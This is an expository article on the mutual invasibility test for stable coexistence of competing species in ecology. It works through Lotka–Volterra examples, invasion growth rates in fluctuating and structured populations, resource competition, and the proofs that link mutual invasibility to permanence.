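# Invasion growth rates and mutual invasibility as the test for stable coexistence

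## What the test asks and what it decides between

Two species coexist when both persist in the same place over the long term. Competition makes this harder. Two plants that draw on the same soil water each leave less for the other, and one may eventually crowd the other out. Mutual invasibility is a test of whether two competitors will coexist. The ecologist supposes that one species has the place to itself, adds a very small number of the other, and works out whether the newcomers would increase, then repeats this with the roles swapped. If each species increases when it is rare and the other is established, the pair passes the test, and ecologists usually conclude that the two coexist stably.

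Every population becomes rare to some degree sooner or later, because a drought or a disease will cut it down. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) draws the intuition behind the test from this fact. A species that persists must be able to increase when it becomes rare, and if every species in a community can do this, they all coexist. Johnson and Hastings consider the intuition imperfect, and it does fail in some cases, but it explains why a test of long-term coexistence looks only at the moments when one species is nearly gone.

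### Growth per head, residents and invaders

The key quantity throughout is the per-capita growth rate, a population's growth rate divided by its size. The population grows when this rate is above zero, shrinks when it is below zero, and only replaces itself at zero. Per-capita growth is easy to confuse with total growth, but the two can move in opposite directions. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause fitted a growth curve to cultures of *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal. On this curve, the population grows at 44.5 individuals a day on the first day, when about 20 are present, and at 200 a day on the second, when 137 are present. Over the same period, per-capita growth falls from 2.18 to 1.46 a day. By the fourth day it is 0.04, because the population is close to 375, the most the vessel can support.

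The resident is the established population, settled into the state it reaches in the long run if nothing disturbs it. That state may be a fixed number, like the 375 in Gause's vessel, a cycle, or a steady pattern of fluctuation. The invader is the population that arrives in very low numbers. Its invasion growth rate is its long-run average per-capita growth rate while it stays too rare to affect the resident. Mutual invasibility means that each of two competitors has a positive invasion growth rate when the other is the resident.

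"Invasion" here is a technical term for growth from rarity. It doesn't imply hostility or foreign origin, and the invader may be a native species that a fire has reduced to a few survivors. Each species takes a turn as the invader, even one that has lived in the place for thousands of years. The invader doesn't have to be an organism. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (2026) models competition among things that copy themselves, where a new type invades an established mixture if it can increase from a low concentration.

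### A model of two competitors

The simplest setting for the test is a pair of equations that carries the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Gause credits Volterra with the first theoretical treatment of two species competing for a common place, in 1926, and Lotka with a further analysis in 1932. The equations are

dN1/dt = r1 N1 (1 − (N1 + a12 N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (1 − (N2 + a21 N1)/K2)

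N1 and N2 are the sizes of the two populations, and dN1/dt is the rate at which the first is changing. r1 is the per-capita growth rate species 1 would have without competition from either species. K1 is its carrying capacity, the population size at which it settles when it lives alone. The competition coefficient, a12, converts individuals of species 2 into the equivalent number of individuals of species 1. If a12 is 0.6, ten individuals of species 2 reduce the growth of species 1 as much as six more of its own would. r2, K2 and a21 are the corresponding constants for species 2.

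Gause explained the coefficients in terms of places. The environment has K1 places for species 1. Each individual of species 1 fills one place, and each individual of species 2 fills a12 of them. The coefficient a12 is zero if the two species live in quite different ways, and close to one if they use the environment in much the same way. It can be well above one if a single individual of species 2 eats or fouls enough to deprive several individuals of species 1. Species 1 grows at its full rate r1 when all its places are vacant, and at a proportionally lower rate as they fill.

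The invasion growth rate of species 1 follows in three steps. Dividing the first equation by N1 gives the per-capita growth rate, r1(1 − (N1 + a12 N2)/K1). Next, species 2 has to be at its long-run state as the resident, and with species 1 absent the second equation comes to rest at N2 = K2. Finally, species 1 is so rare that N1 is practically zero. Putting both values into the per-capita rate leaves

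r1(1 − a12 K2/K1)

and for species 2, by the same steps, r2(1 − a21 K1/K2).

Suppose K1 = 100 and K2 = 80, r1 = 0.5 and r2 = 0.4 per year, and a12 = 0.6 and a21 = 0.5. When species 2 is the resident, its 80 individuals fill 0.6 × 80 = 48 of the 100 places for species 1. That leaves 52 per cent vacant, so species 1 invades at 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26 per year. When species 1 is the resident, its 100 individuals fill 0.5 × 100 = 50 of the 80 places for species 2. That leaves 37.5 per cent vacant, so species 2 invades at 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15 per year. Both rates are positive, so the pair passes the test.

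The final population sizes have to be calculated separately. Both populations stay constant when N1 + 0.6 N2 = 100 and N2 + 0.5 N1 = 80, which gives about 74 of species 1 and 43 of species 2. Each is less numerous than it would be alone, but their combined total of 117 is more than either could reach by itself. The test can be done without these figures because it uses only each species' growth rate when it is rare and the other is at the population size it reaches alone.

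### Four outcomes

Species 2 can invade because a21 is low. If a21 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the 100 residents of species 1 take up the equivalent of 90 places where species 2 has only 80, so the invasion growth rate of species 2 drops to 0.4 × (1 − 90/80) = −0.05. The rate for species 1 is still 0.26 because it does not depend on a21. Species 1 can then invade a population of species 2 but not vice versa, so species 2 dies out.

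A coefficient of 0.9 is below one, so an individual of species 1 holds back species 2 less than another individual of species 2 would. Species 2 still loses because it faces so many individuals of species 1. The carrying capacities therefore matter as much as the coefficients. A lecture in UNBC's *BIOL 410 Population and Community Ecology* gives two examples for an invader with a carrying capacity of 100. A resident with a carrying capacity of 200 keeps the invader out if the coefficient is above 0.5, while a resident with a carrying capacity of 50 does so only if the coefficient is above 2.

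If a12 is also raised to 1.5, the 80 residents of species 2 fill the equivalent of 120 places, but species 1 has only 100. The invasion growth rate of species 1 becomes 0.5 × (1 − 120/100) = −0.10, so neither species can invade a population of the other. In this case, called founder control, whichever species establishes itself first stays. In the remaining case, a12 stays at 1.5 and a21 returns to 0.5, and species 2 excludes species 1.

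| a12 | a21 | Invasion growth rate of species 1 | Invasion growth rate of species 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | Both persist |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.26 | −0.05 | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.15 | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.05 | Founder control |

Neuhauser and Pacala call the last outcome "founder control" in *An Explicitly Spatial Version of the Lotka–Volterra Model with Interspecific Competition*. *Sink Habitats Can Alter Ecological Outcomes* calls it a "priority effect", and the review *Synthetic Ecosystems* calls it "bistability". "Bistability" emphasizes starting numbers, and the winner does depend on them if both species arrive together. Kisdi and Geritz (2003) call coexistence "protected" when each species can invade the other's equilibrium population.

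The growth rates r1 and r2 set how fast an invader grows or shrinks, but they don't affect which of the four outcomes occurs, because the sign depends only on the bracket. Both brackets are positive when a12 is less than K1/K2 and a21 is less than K2/K1, which means that each species must hold back its own growth more than it holds back the other's. In the first example, one extra individual of species 2 uses up 1/80 (1.25 per cent) of the room for its own species, but only 0.6/100 (0.6 per cent) of the room for species 1. An abundant species 2 therefore reaches its own limit while there is still room for species 1. In founder control, each species holds back the other more than itself, so whichever is abundant keeps the other out.

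The same sorting works in models with more biological detail. *Incorporating the soil environment and microbial community into plant competition theory* applies it to plants that compete through their litter and the soil microbes they encourage, and the final states fall into four classes comparable to those of the Lotka–Volterra model.

### Three meanings of coexistence

So far, "coexist" has loosely meant that both populations persist. Ecologists use the word in several ways, and the test is more relevant to some of them than to others. In *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) try to untangle the definitions, which they say separate schools developed on their own over most of a century.

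The least demanding meaning of coexistence is that there is some state in which all the species would remain if undisturbed. In the founder-control example, with a12 at 1.5 and a21 at 0.9, that state is about 57 individuals of species 1 and 29 of species 2. But it is unstable. Removing four individuals of species 2 makes the community drift slowly to species 1 alone, and removing four of species 1 instead makes it drift to species 2 alone. No real population could stay at such a point for long, so the existence of a joint state is weak evidence of coexistence. Its absence is more informative. In the case where species 1 excludes species 2, the same calculation gives 113 of species 1 and −22 of species 2, so there is no joint state, because a population cannot be negative.

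A more useful meaning is recovery from small disturbances, like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. The first example qualifies because the populations return to 74 and 43 after a few individuals are removed. Ecologists check for this by calculating how fast a community returns to equilibrium after a very small push. But the bowl may have a rim, and this calculation doesn't show how large a push would send the ball over it.

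A community is permanent if, from any start with all its species present, every species ends up above some fixed positive density. Populations can keep cycling or fluctuating above that density. If a flood removes nearly all of one species, that species will recover as long as some individuals survive. Spaak and Schreiber (2023) argue in *Building modern coexistence theory from the ground up* that permanence is the right concept of coexistence for any criterion based on invasion growth rates, at least in models without random variation. For models with random variation, they use a counterpart called stochastic persistence.

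The test addresses permanence, because a large disturbance leaves a species rare and the invasion growth rate measures what happens to a rare species. In the Lotka–Volterra model of two competitors, the distinction between permanence and recovery from small disturbances hardly matters, since the two species also reach a joint equilibrium that recovers from small disturbances from any other start with both present. In other models it can matter a good deal. Spaak and Schreiber point out that a community may have a stable equilibrium with all its species and still not be permanent, because it also has a stable state with some of them missing. Under those conditions, two competitors could live together for centuries and still fail the test. A negative invasion growth rate shows only that the pair would not survive every disturbance, and they may still be able to live together.

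Being found in the same survey is different from coexisting in any of these three senses. When a21 is 0.9, species 2 is heading for extinction, but once rare it declines by only about 5 per cent a year and takes about fourteen years to halve. A botanist who visited during that decline would count both species and might reasonably suppose that they coexist. Clark and colleagues call such a community transient and warn that it can be hard to tell from a settled one by observation alone.

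### Where the criterion came from

Gause's experiments popularised the idea that competitors must differ in their needs to coexist. In 1970 Simon Levin gave this idea a general form: in a large class of models, the number of species that coexist stably at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of factors that limit their growth. Applying this to a real community requires identifying the limiting factors, which Levin expected to be "extremely difficult". Clark and colleagues describe two ways around this problem, invasion analysis and calculating the return from small disturbances. Invasion analysis works because the growth rate of a rare species reflects every factor that limits it, whether or not anyone has identified them.

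Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins stated the criterion in 1967. In the passage that Spaak and Schreiber quote, they wrote that a community keeps all its species "if any one of them can increase when rare" while the others are at the equilibrium they would reach without it. "Any one" has to mean each of them in turn. MacArthur and Levins offered no proof. Michael Turelli used the criterion from 1978 onward in his work on how similar two competitors can be and still coexist when their environment varies at random. Clark and colleagues quote his 1981 statement that its validity as a test for stable coexistence had "not yet been proven", and in 1986 he still called it a "heuristic coexistence criterion".

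Ecologists used the invasibility test before anyone had proved that it guaranteed coexistence. It often gave simpler predictions than calculating return rates, and it could handle large disturbances and communities that never settle to fixed numbers. In 1989, Chesson and Ellner's *Invasibility and stochastic boundedness in monotonic competition models* proved that mutual invasibility implies coexistence for two competitors in a class of models with a randomly varying environment, as Turelli had conjectured.

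## How an invasion growth rate is calculated

The calculation for the Lotka–Volterra pair took only a few lines because the resident population was constant and individuals of the same species were identical in the model. The same steps apply when resident populations fluctuate and when invaders differ in age or location, but each step needs more care.

The ecologist first runs the model with the resident but without the invader until the starting conditions no longer matter. Everything the invader will meet has to settle, including predators, resources, weather and the resident's numbers. If conditions keep drifting in one direction, there is no long-run state to average over, though Johnson and Hastings accept drift that is slow compared with the invasion. Lake plankton probably invade within a couple of years, so an ecologist can ignore a climate that changes over decades. The rate for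 a maple might take 500,000 years to converge, and no model of today's forest would still apply by then.

Next, the ecologist sets the invader's effects on its surroundings and on its own growth to zero, so twice as many invaders would leave twice as many offspring. In practice, the invader has to be rare enough not to change any growth rate, but numerous enough for chance births and deaths to average out.

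The last step is to average the invader's per-capita growth over the resident's long-run state. Let f(z) be the invader's per-capita growth rate when the resident and the environment are in state z, and let z(t) be their state at time t. Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022), in *Permanence via Invasion Graphs*, define the invasion growth rate as

r = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ f(z(t)) dt

The integral adds up per-capita growth over a time T, and dividing by T gives the average. The limit is the value this average approaches as T increases. If the resident is at an equilibrium z*, the average is f(z*), which is how we got the Lotka–Volterra rates of 0.26 and 0.15. If the resident repeats a cycle of length P, averaging over one cycle is enough, and the rate is (1/P) ∫₀ᴾ f(z(t)) dt. Wu and Okuyama (2012), in *Adaptive and variable intraguild predators facilitate local coexistence*, use both forms for a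 predator that eats its competitor. They insert the resident's equilibrium densities where it settles down and integrate over a full period where it cycles.

If the resident species 2 spends half its time at 60 individuals and half at 100, instead of staying at 80, species 1 grows when rare at 0.32 per year half the time and at 0.20 the other half. Its average rate is 0.26, the same as with a constant 80 residents. The average number of residents is enough to calculate this rate because per-capita growth in the Lotka–Volterra model falls linearly with the number of residents.

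Most organisms respond nonlinearly to their environment, so an invader's average growth rate can differ from its growth rate under average conditions. Take an invader that gains R/(1 + R) per day from food at level R and dies at a rate of 0.75. If the resident makes food alternate between 1 and 9, the invader's growth rate alternates between −0.25 and +0.15 and averages −0.05. At the mean food level of 5, its growth rate would be +0.08, which has the wrong sign. Using average conditions can also make a successful invader look unable to invade. Hofbauer and Schreiber cite a model by McGehee and Armstrong in which a predator and its prey cycle around an equilibrium without settling there. A second predator may be able to invade the cycle even though its growth rate at the equilibrium is negative.

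### Averaging yearly growth factors

For populations that breed once a year, ecologists often use a yearly growth factor, the number of individuals at the end of the year divided by the number at the start. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and an invader population doubles in good years and shrinks to 0.6 of its size in bad years. One good year and one bad year multiply the population by 1.2, so it grows in the long run. If bad years cut it to 0.45 instead, the two years multiply it by 0.9 and it declines, even though the arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.45 is 1.225.

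Growth factors multiply from year to year, so the average has to be taken over their logarithms, which add:

(ln 2 + ln 0.6)/2 = (0.693 − 0.511)/2 = +0.09 a year

(ln 2 + ln 0.45)/2 = (0.693 − 0.799)/2 = −0.05 a year

The average of the logarithms of the yearly factors is the same long-run average as before, because each logarithm is the per-capita growth added up over that year. Exponentiating this average gives the geometric mean of the factors. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, trace its use to work by Lewontin and Cohen and by Gillespie on natural selection in changing environments.

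The arithmetic mean describes the average over many separate populations. With growth factors of 2 in good years and 0.45 in bad years, a population that has ten of each ends up at 35 per cent of its starting size. The average over a very large number of such populations grows 58-fold over the same twenty years, because a few of them have unusually many good years. Over time, the share of populations above their starting size falls towards zero. The log average isn't a chance of survival either, as the title of *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* states.

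### Why the resident's own average is zero

A population's average per-capita growth over a time T is (ln N(T) − ln N(0))/T, where N is its size. For a resident, this average approaches zero as T gets longer, because a resident neither dies out nor grows without limit. If its population always stays between 20 and 500, for example, the difference in the logarithms cannot exceed ln 25, or about 3.2, so the average is at most 0.032 a year over a century and 0.0032 over a millennium. Hofbauer and Schreiber prove that the average approaches zero for populations that change continuously. Schreiber (2025), in *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems*, extends the proof to populations that also suffer sudden events at intervals, such as floods or harvests.

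The invader's growth rate is therefore also the difference between its rate and the resident's, because both live under the same conditions and the resident's average rate is zero. A positive rate means that the invader does better than the resident under the conditions the resident has helped to create. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define ‘Fitness’ for General Ecological Scenarios?*, use the same rate to define the fitness of a new mutant in an established population.

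Schreiber applies the method to an experiment by Yi and Dean on two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, each resistant to a different antibiotic. Whenever a culture reached a set density, Yi and Dean diluted it 100-fold into fresh medium containing the other antibiotic. Suppose strain 1 grows at 0.4 an hour with one drug and 0.2 with the other, and strain 2 has the reverse. When strain 1 is the resident, it multiplies 100-fold in each flask and each dilution cancels that growth, so its average growth rate is zero. A few cells of strain 2 grow half as fast as the resident in one flask, multiplying 10-fold, and twice as fast in the other, multiplying 10,000-fold. Over two transfers, strain 2 therefore grows 100,000-fold and is diluted 10,000-fold, a net tenfold gain. Its invasion growth rate is (ln 10)/2, or 1.15 per transfer.

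Strain 1 invades strain 2 at the same rate, so the pair passes the test even though both strains grow at the same average speed over the two drugs. The resident takes twice as long to fill the flask in which it grows slowly, and the invader grows fast in that flask.

The resident's zero average growth rate also gives its mean population size without a simulation. If fires strike the Lotka–Volterra pair at random, on average once in ten years, and each kills half of species 1 and 90 per cent of species 2, they change the log population size of species 1 by an average of (ln 0.5)/10, or −0.069, a year. For species 1 to average zero growth as the resident, its growth rate between fires, 0.5 × (1 − N1/100), must average 0.069, so its mean population is 86 individuals. With 86 residents present, a rare species 2 grows at 0.185 a year between fires, while the fires change its log population size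 by an average of (ln 0.1)/10, or −0.230, a year. Its invasion growth rate is therefore −0.05, compared with 0.15 without fires.

An arithmetic calculation would subtract only 0.09 a year for the fires (a tenth of 90 per cent), giving species 2 a rate of +0.09. In *Competitive Lotka-Volterra systems with random catastrophes*, Ferragu, Marguet and Smadi (2026) prove that the log average determines the outcome in a model of this kind, and that the arithmetic rate is always too high.

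### Populations with ages, stages or places

A seedling and a mature tree do not contribute equally to next year's population, so a count of individuals can mislead. Suppose a rare invader has J juveniles and A adults. With the resident in its long-run state, each adult leaves 2.2 juveniles alive a year later, half of the adults survive, and 30 per cent of the juveniles become adults:

next year's J = 2.2 A

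next year's A = 0.3 J + 0.5 A

One hundred adults become 270 individuals after one year, 201 after two, and 279 after three. The swings fade as the mix of stages settles at two juveniles per adult, and the population then multiplies by 1.1 every year. That factor is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, the table of coefficients in the two equations. It is the larger solution of λ² = 0.5λ + 0.66, and its natural logarithm, 0.095 a year, is the invasion growth rate. Johnson and Hastings point out that the mix of stages must settle while the invader is still rare, or the calculation has no single answer.

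The resident can lower any of these coefficients, for instance by crowding out seedlings or starving adults. According to *Using theory-driven Integrated Population Models to evaluate competitive outcomes in stage-structured systems* (2025), a population of this type just replaces itself when the number of juveniles per adult equals the adult death rate divided by juvenile survival. Here that is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, so the invader grows if competition leaves it more than 1.67 juveniles per adult. For one set of parameter values in the paper, species 1 would exclude species 2 if competition reduced only fecundity, and species 2 would exclude species 1 if it reduced only survival, but the two coexist when it reduces both. An invasion growth rate calculated from only part of the life cycle can therefore predict the wrong outcome.

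Places work in the same way as stages. Schreiber gives a matrix for a consumer that lives in two patches and sends a share of its offspring to the other patch each year. Suppose the population multiplies each year by 1.5 in the good patch and by 0.5 in the poor one. If half of the offspring move, a rare population spreads evenly between the patches and only replaces itself, with an overall factor of 1.0. If a tenth move, 86 per cent of the population ends up in the good patch, and the overall factor is 1.36. Barabás, D’Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson’s coexistence theory*, write this gain as the covariance between growth and relative density, which is added to the average rate over places to give the rate for the whole landscape. For populations spread over continuous space, *Stochastic Persistence in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) defines the rate from the invader's total population. An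 absent species has no spatial pattern, so the definition has to cover every pattern in which a rare invader might settle.

When conditions fluctuate, the matrix changes from year to year and the mix of stages never fully settles. Roth and Schreiber (2013), in *Persistence in Fluctuating Environments for Interacting Structured Populations*, multiply the yearly matrices together, take the logarithm of the size of the product and divide by the number of years. As the number of years grows, the result approaches the dominant Lyapunov exponent, which is the general form of the invasion growth rate. It reduces to the logarithm of the dominant eigenvalue when the matrix is constant, and to the log average when all individuals are alike.

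Averaging the eigenvalues of the separate years would give a different result. Suppose half of the adults survive each year. In wet years each adult produces 4 young but only a tenth of the existing juveniles mature, and in dry years each adult produces 0.4 young but half of the existing juveniles mature. The population would shrink by 7 per cent a year if every year were wet and by 24 per cent a year if every year were dry. If wet and dry years alternate, it grows by 50 per cent a year, because many of the young produced in wet years mature in the dry years that follow. The growth rate therefore depends on the order of the years as well as their frequency.

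Exact formulas for the Lyapunov exponent are rare, so Metz and colleagues recommend approximations when the environment varies little, and simulation otherwise. They admit that predicting long-term growth by simulating it may look perverse. The theory is still needed to establish that there is a single rate for the simulation to estimate.

### Competitors that share one resource

In these examples the resident's effect on the invader was given in advance. When two species compete for a single resource, it follows from how the resident uses that resource. Barabás and colleagues illustrate this with birds that compete for nest sites. Species j has a per-capita growth rate of b_j F − m_j, where F is the fraction of sites that are empty, b_j is its birth rate when all sites are empty and m_j is its death rate. A resident fills sites until births only replace deaths, which leaves F = m/b for that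 species. Ecologists call this level R*, the amount of the resource at which a population exactly replaces itself. Putting the resident's R* into the invader's growth rate gives

r_invader = b_invader × (R*_resident − R*_invader)

The invader grows only if it needs fewer empty sites than the resident leaves. Suppose species A has b = 0.5 and m = 0.10, so its R* is 0.20, and species B has b = 0.8 and m = 0.24, so its R* is 0.30. B breeds faster, but a population of A leaves only 20 per cent of the sites empty and B needs 30 per cent. B's invasion growth rate is 0.8 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.08, and A's is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = +0.05. The two rates have opposite signs unless the species have the same R*, so two species that share a single resource in this way never pass the test.

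Barabás and colleagues show that fluctuations in the number of empty sites make no difference here. Growth depends linearly on F, so the species with the lower R* wins at the same rate however F varies. Where growth levels off as the resource increases, fluctuations can change the result, as they did for the invader with alternating food.

Microbiologists study the same kind of competition in a chemostat, a vessel that receives fresh nutrient solution and loses an equal volume of culture at a constant rate. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) defines R* as the "break-even concentration" at which growth equals removal. *Comparison of the global dynamics for two chemostat-like models* (2018) gives R* = bδ/(a − δ) for a species that grows at rate aR/(b + R) when the nutrient is at level R, where the removal rate δ is below a.

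R* therefore depends on the removal rate as well as on the growth parameters a and b. For example, suppose species C has a = 1 and b = 1, and species D has a = 2 and b = 6. At a removal rate of 0.5, C breaks even at a nutrient level of 1 and D at 2, so C excludes D. At a removal rate of 0.9, C breaks even at 9 and D at 4.9, so D excludes C if the inflow contains enough nutrient to support D.

Experiments have generally supported the prediction. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75 per cent of tests supported it, and another in which 23 of 25 phytoplankton studies strongly supported it. Clark and colleagues add that most of the evidence comes from a few grassland and phytoplankton systems. They also describe how the rule extends to several resources. Two species can coexist on two resources if each has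 the lower R* for a different resource, and if consumption and resource supply meet certain other conditions.

### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

Species that draw on partly different resources hold each other back less than they would if they shared everything. In the Lotka–Volterra model, two numbers summarise the balance between them. They come from the two invasion conditions, a12 < K1/K2 and a21 < K2/K1, which combine into

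a12 < K1/K2 < 1/a21

Multiplying all three parts by √(a21/a12) makes the limits symmetrical:

√(a12 a21) < (K1/K2) √(a21/a12) < 1/√(a12 a21)

The quantity on the left is the niche overlap, which measures how strongly the species compete with each other relative to how strongly each competes with itself. The quantity in the middle is the fitness ratio, which measures the advantage of species 1 over species 2. The pair passes the test when the fitness ratio lies between the overlap and its inverse. In the running example, the overlap is √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.55, so the fitness ratio must lie between 0.55 and 1.83. It is 1.25 × √(0.5/0.6) = 1.14, so the pair passes.

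| a12 | a21 | Niche overlap | Fitness ratio | Inverse of overlap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.14 | 1.83 | Both persist |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 1.53 | 1.36 | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1.15 | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.86 | Founder control |

Species with less overlap can coexist despite a larger difference in fitness. At an overlap of 0.95, the fitness ratio must lie between 0.95 and 1.05 for coexistence, and at an overlap of 1, no ratio allows it. When overlap exceeds 1, the lower limit becomes the upper one, and a ratio between the two limits leads to founder control.

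Raising a21 from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both overlap and fitness, so the two are not independent. Barabás and colleagues accept that separating them is useful when ecologists do it judiciously, but complain that simplified versions have been used to support false claims, including the claim that the theory proves arbitrarily similar species can coexist stably.

The fires in the earlier example do not change either competition coefficient, so the overlap stays at 0.55. But they reduce the average number at which each species lives alone, from 100 to 86 for species 1 and from 80 to 34 for species 2. With these averages in place of K1 and K2, the fitness ratio rises to 2.32, above the limit of 1.83, and species 2 can no longer invade. The growth rates r1 and r2, which did not affect the outcome without fires, now do because they determine how quickly each species recovers.

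Ferragu and colleagues show that the species that suffers more from each catastrophe may still benefit from them. In one example where every catastrophe is harsher on type 1, type 2 excludes type 1 when there are no catastrophes, the two coexist at a rate of one catastrophe per unit of time, and type 1 excludes type 2 at a rate of 1.8. The outcome depends on each type's losses relative to its own growth rate, so a type that grows fast enough can lose more in each catastrophe and still gain an advantage over the other.

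For fluctuating conditions in general, Chesson's partition splits the invasion growth rate further. One term measures differences between species in how nonlinearly their growth responds to the resource (relative nonlinearity), and another measures how much good conditions coincide with weak competition (the storage effect).

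## Why two positive rates guarantee coexistence for two competitors

An invasion growth rate applies when one species is rare and the other has settled into its long-run state, whereas permanence covers every start with both species present. In the running example, where species 1 invades at 0.26 a year and species 2 at 0.15, the community could start with a single individual of each species in an otherwise empty meadow, or with 200 of species 1, twice its carrying capacity, and a single individual of species 2. Neither rate applies directly to these starts. The rates also don't describe what happens after an invasion succeeds. The invader could in principle become so abundant that the resident crashes, then crash itself, with each crash deeper than the last.

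A proof of permanence has to exclude this, and showing that neither species dies out is not enough. Jansen and Sigmund (1998), in *Shaken not stirred*, illustrate the difference with the Lotka–Volterra equations for a predator and prey that do not limit their own growth. Each starting point leads to its own endless cycle, and neither species disappears. But some cycles pass arbitrarily close to zero, so no single positive lower bound holds for all of them. Small random disturbances push the populations from one cycle to another until eventually one species is too sparse to survive.

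### What the proof assumes

For two competitors, the guarantee depends mainly on three conditions. First, both populations eventually stay below some fixed ceiling, whatever their starting sizes. Second, each species grows from low numbers when it is alone, so an empty habitat fills up. Third, the invader's growth rate has the same sign, positive or negative, in every long-run state where the resident might settle when alone. Hofbauer and Schreiber need this last condition to exclude cases like McGehee and Armstrong's predators, where the sign differs between the equilibrium and the cycle.

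The running example meets all three conditions. Each species shrinks when above its carrying capacity, grows from low numbers when alone, and has only one long-run state without the other.

The models also assume no immigration, so a species that disappears cannot return. They treat populations as densities that can take any positive value, so a population can approach zero but never reach it in a finite time.

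### A product that rises near extinction

Mathematicians often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that changes in only one direction as the system moves. The energy of a ball rolling in a bowl is one example, since friction can only reduce it. Proving coexistence calls for a quantity that rises whenever a species is close to extinction. A quantity that rises at every moment is often hard to find, because the resident may be fluctuating. Hofbauer (1981), in *A general cooperation theorem for hypercycles*, combined Lyapunov functions with time averages, so that the quantity only has to rise on average over a long enough period. He applied the method to hypercycles, rings of self-copying molecules in which each type helps the next to copy itself, but it also works for species.

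For two species, the quantity is a weighted product of their densities:

P = N1^p1 × N2^p2

We can choose any positive numbers as the weights p1 and p2. P is zero when either species is absent and positive when both are present. Its logarithm is p1 ln N1 + p2 ln N2, so the growth rate of P is the weighted sum of the two per-capita growth rates.

Suppose one or both species stay close to extinction for a long time. Any species that is not rare then behaves almost as if it were alone and approaches its long-run state. The average growth rate of P therefore approaches the weighted sum at a long-run state with at least one species missing. The running example has three such states, and with both weights equal to one, the sums are as follows.

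| Long-run state | Growth rate of species 1 | Growth rate of species 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both species absent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Species 1 alone, at 100 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Species 2 alone, at 80 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |

A resident's average growth rate is always zero. Roth and Schreiber point out that this is why the general condition reduces to mutual invasibility for two competitors that can each live alone. The resident drops out of the sum, leaving only the invader's rate multiplied by its weight. If both invasion growth rates are positive, any positive weights satisfy the condition.

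The choice of weights matters when one of the rates is negative. Suppose a prey species grows at 0.5 a year when rare, and its predator declines at 0.8 a year without prey. When both are almost absent, the weighted sum of their growth rates is −0.3 with equal weights, but 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2 if the prey's weight is doubled. If the predator can also invade the established prey, the pair meets the condition.

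Since all three sums in the table are positive, P rises on average near extinction, so no trajectory with both species present can remain there. Nor can a trajectory keep leaving and coming back closer each time, because the ceiling on the populations limits how fast either can shrink, and P can therefore lose only a limited fraction of its value during the time the averaging takes. In the long run, P stays above some positive level. Since neither density can exceed its ceiling, both densities must then stay above some positive floor.

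The floor is easy to work out for the running example. With equal weights, P is simply N1 × N2, and its growth rate is

0.9 − 0.0075 N1 − 0.008 N2

Once species 1 is below 100 and species 2 is below 80, this rate is positive whenever the product is less than 1,875, so the product rises to at least 1,875 from any starting point. Since species 1 cannot exceed 100, species 2 must then number at least 1,875/100, or about 19. Likewise, species 1 must number at least 1,875/80, or about 23. The populations settle well above these minimums, at 74 and 43.

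P need not rise at every moment. When species 1 starts at 200 and species 2 at one, P falls from 200 to about 128 in a little over two years, then rises. It falls mainly because species 1 is overcrowded and shrinking, though species 2 also declines by about 3 per cent before the crowding eases enough for it to grow.

The argument correctly fails when one of the two rates is negative. If a21 is 0.9, species 2 has a growth rate of −0.05 in the state with species 1 alone, and multiplying that rate by a positive weight cannot make it positive.

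The result can also be proved without Hofbauer's method. In *A Unified Approach to Persistence*, Hofbauer (1989) showed that essentially all the persistence theorems known at the time, including his own, follow quickly from an older result by Ura and Kimura. Their result describes how trajectories behave near a bounded set that trajectories starting inside it never leave. Here, that set consists of all the bounded states with at least one species missing.

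### When the environment varies at random

Permanence is too strict a requirement under environmental stochasticity, which is random variation in conditions, such as weather, that affects a whole population together. If half of all years are bad and each bad year multiplies a population by 0.6, ten bad years in a row leave it at 0.6 per cent of its original size. A run of ten bad years will eventually occur, and so will a run of twenty, so no species can stay above a fixed minimum size for ever, even if it recovers well every time.

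Chesson proposed a weaker requirement, stochastic boundedness, in 1978 and 1982. A species with density X(t) at time t meets it if there is some random quantity U, always positive, such that

Pr(X(t) > x) ≥ Pr(U > x) for every density x and every time t

Pr stands for probability. For any small risk, say 1 per cent, there is a density so low that the chance of the population being below it is at most 1 per cent at any date, whether after ten years or ten thousand. A species on its way to extinction has no such density, because its chance of being below any given level rises towards certainty.

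Chesson and Ellner proved that two competitors both meet this requirement if both invasion growth rates are positive. Their theorem applies to models that advance in steps, such as years, under these conditions:

- Conditions in each year are independent of those in other years and have the same probabilities. Within a year they can be correlated, so a wet spring can favour both species.
- A population's density is enough to describe it. Differences in age or size either do not matter or follow from the density and the environment.
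- More individuals of a species this year never mean fewer of that species next year, and more of its competitor never mean more of it. Models with this property are called monotonic.
- Each species, when alone, settles into a single steady pattern of fluctuation above zero.

The guarantee also requires some technical conditions, one of which ensures that growth at zero density reliably predicts growth at very low density.

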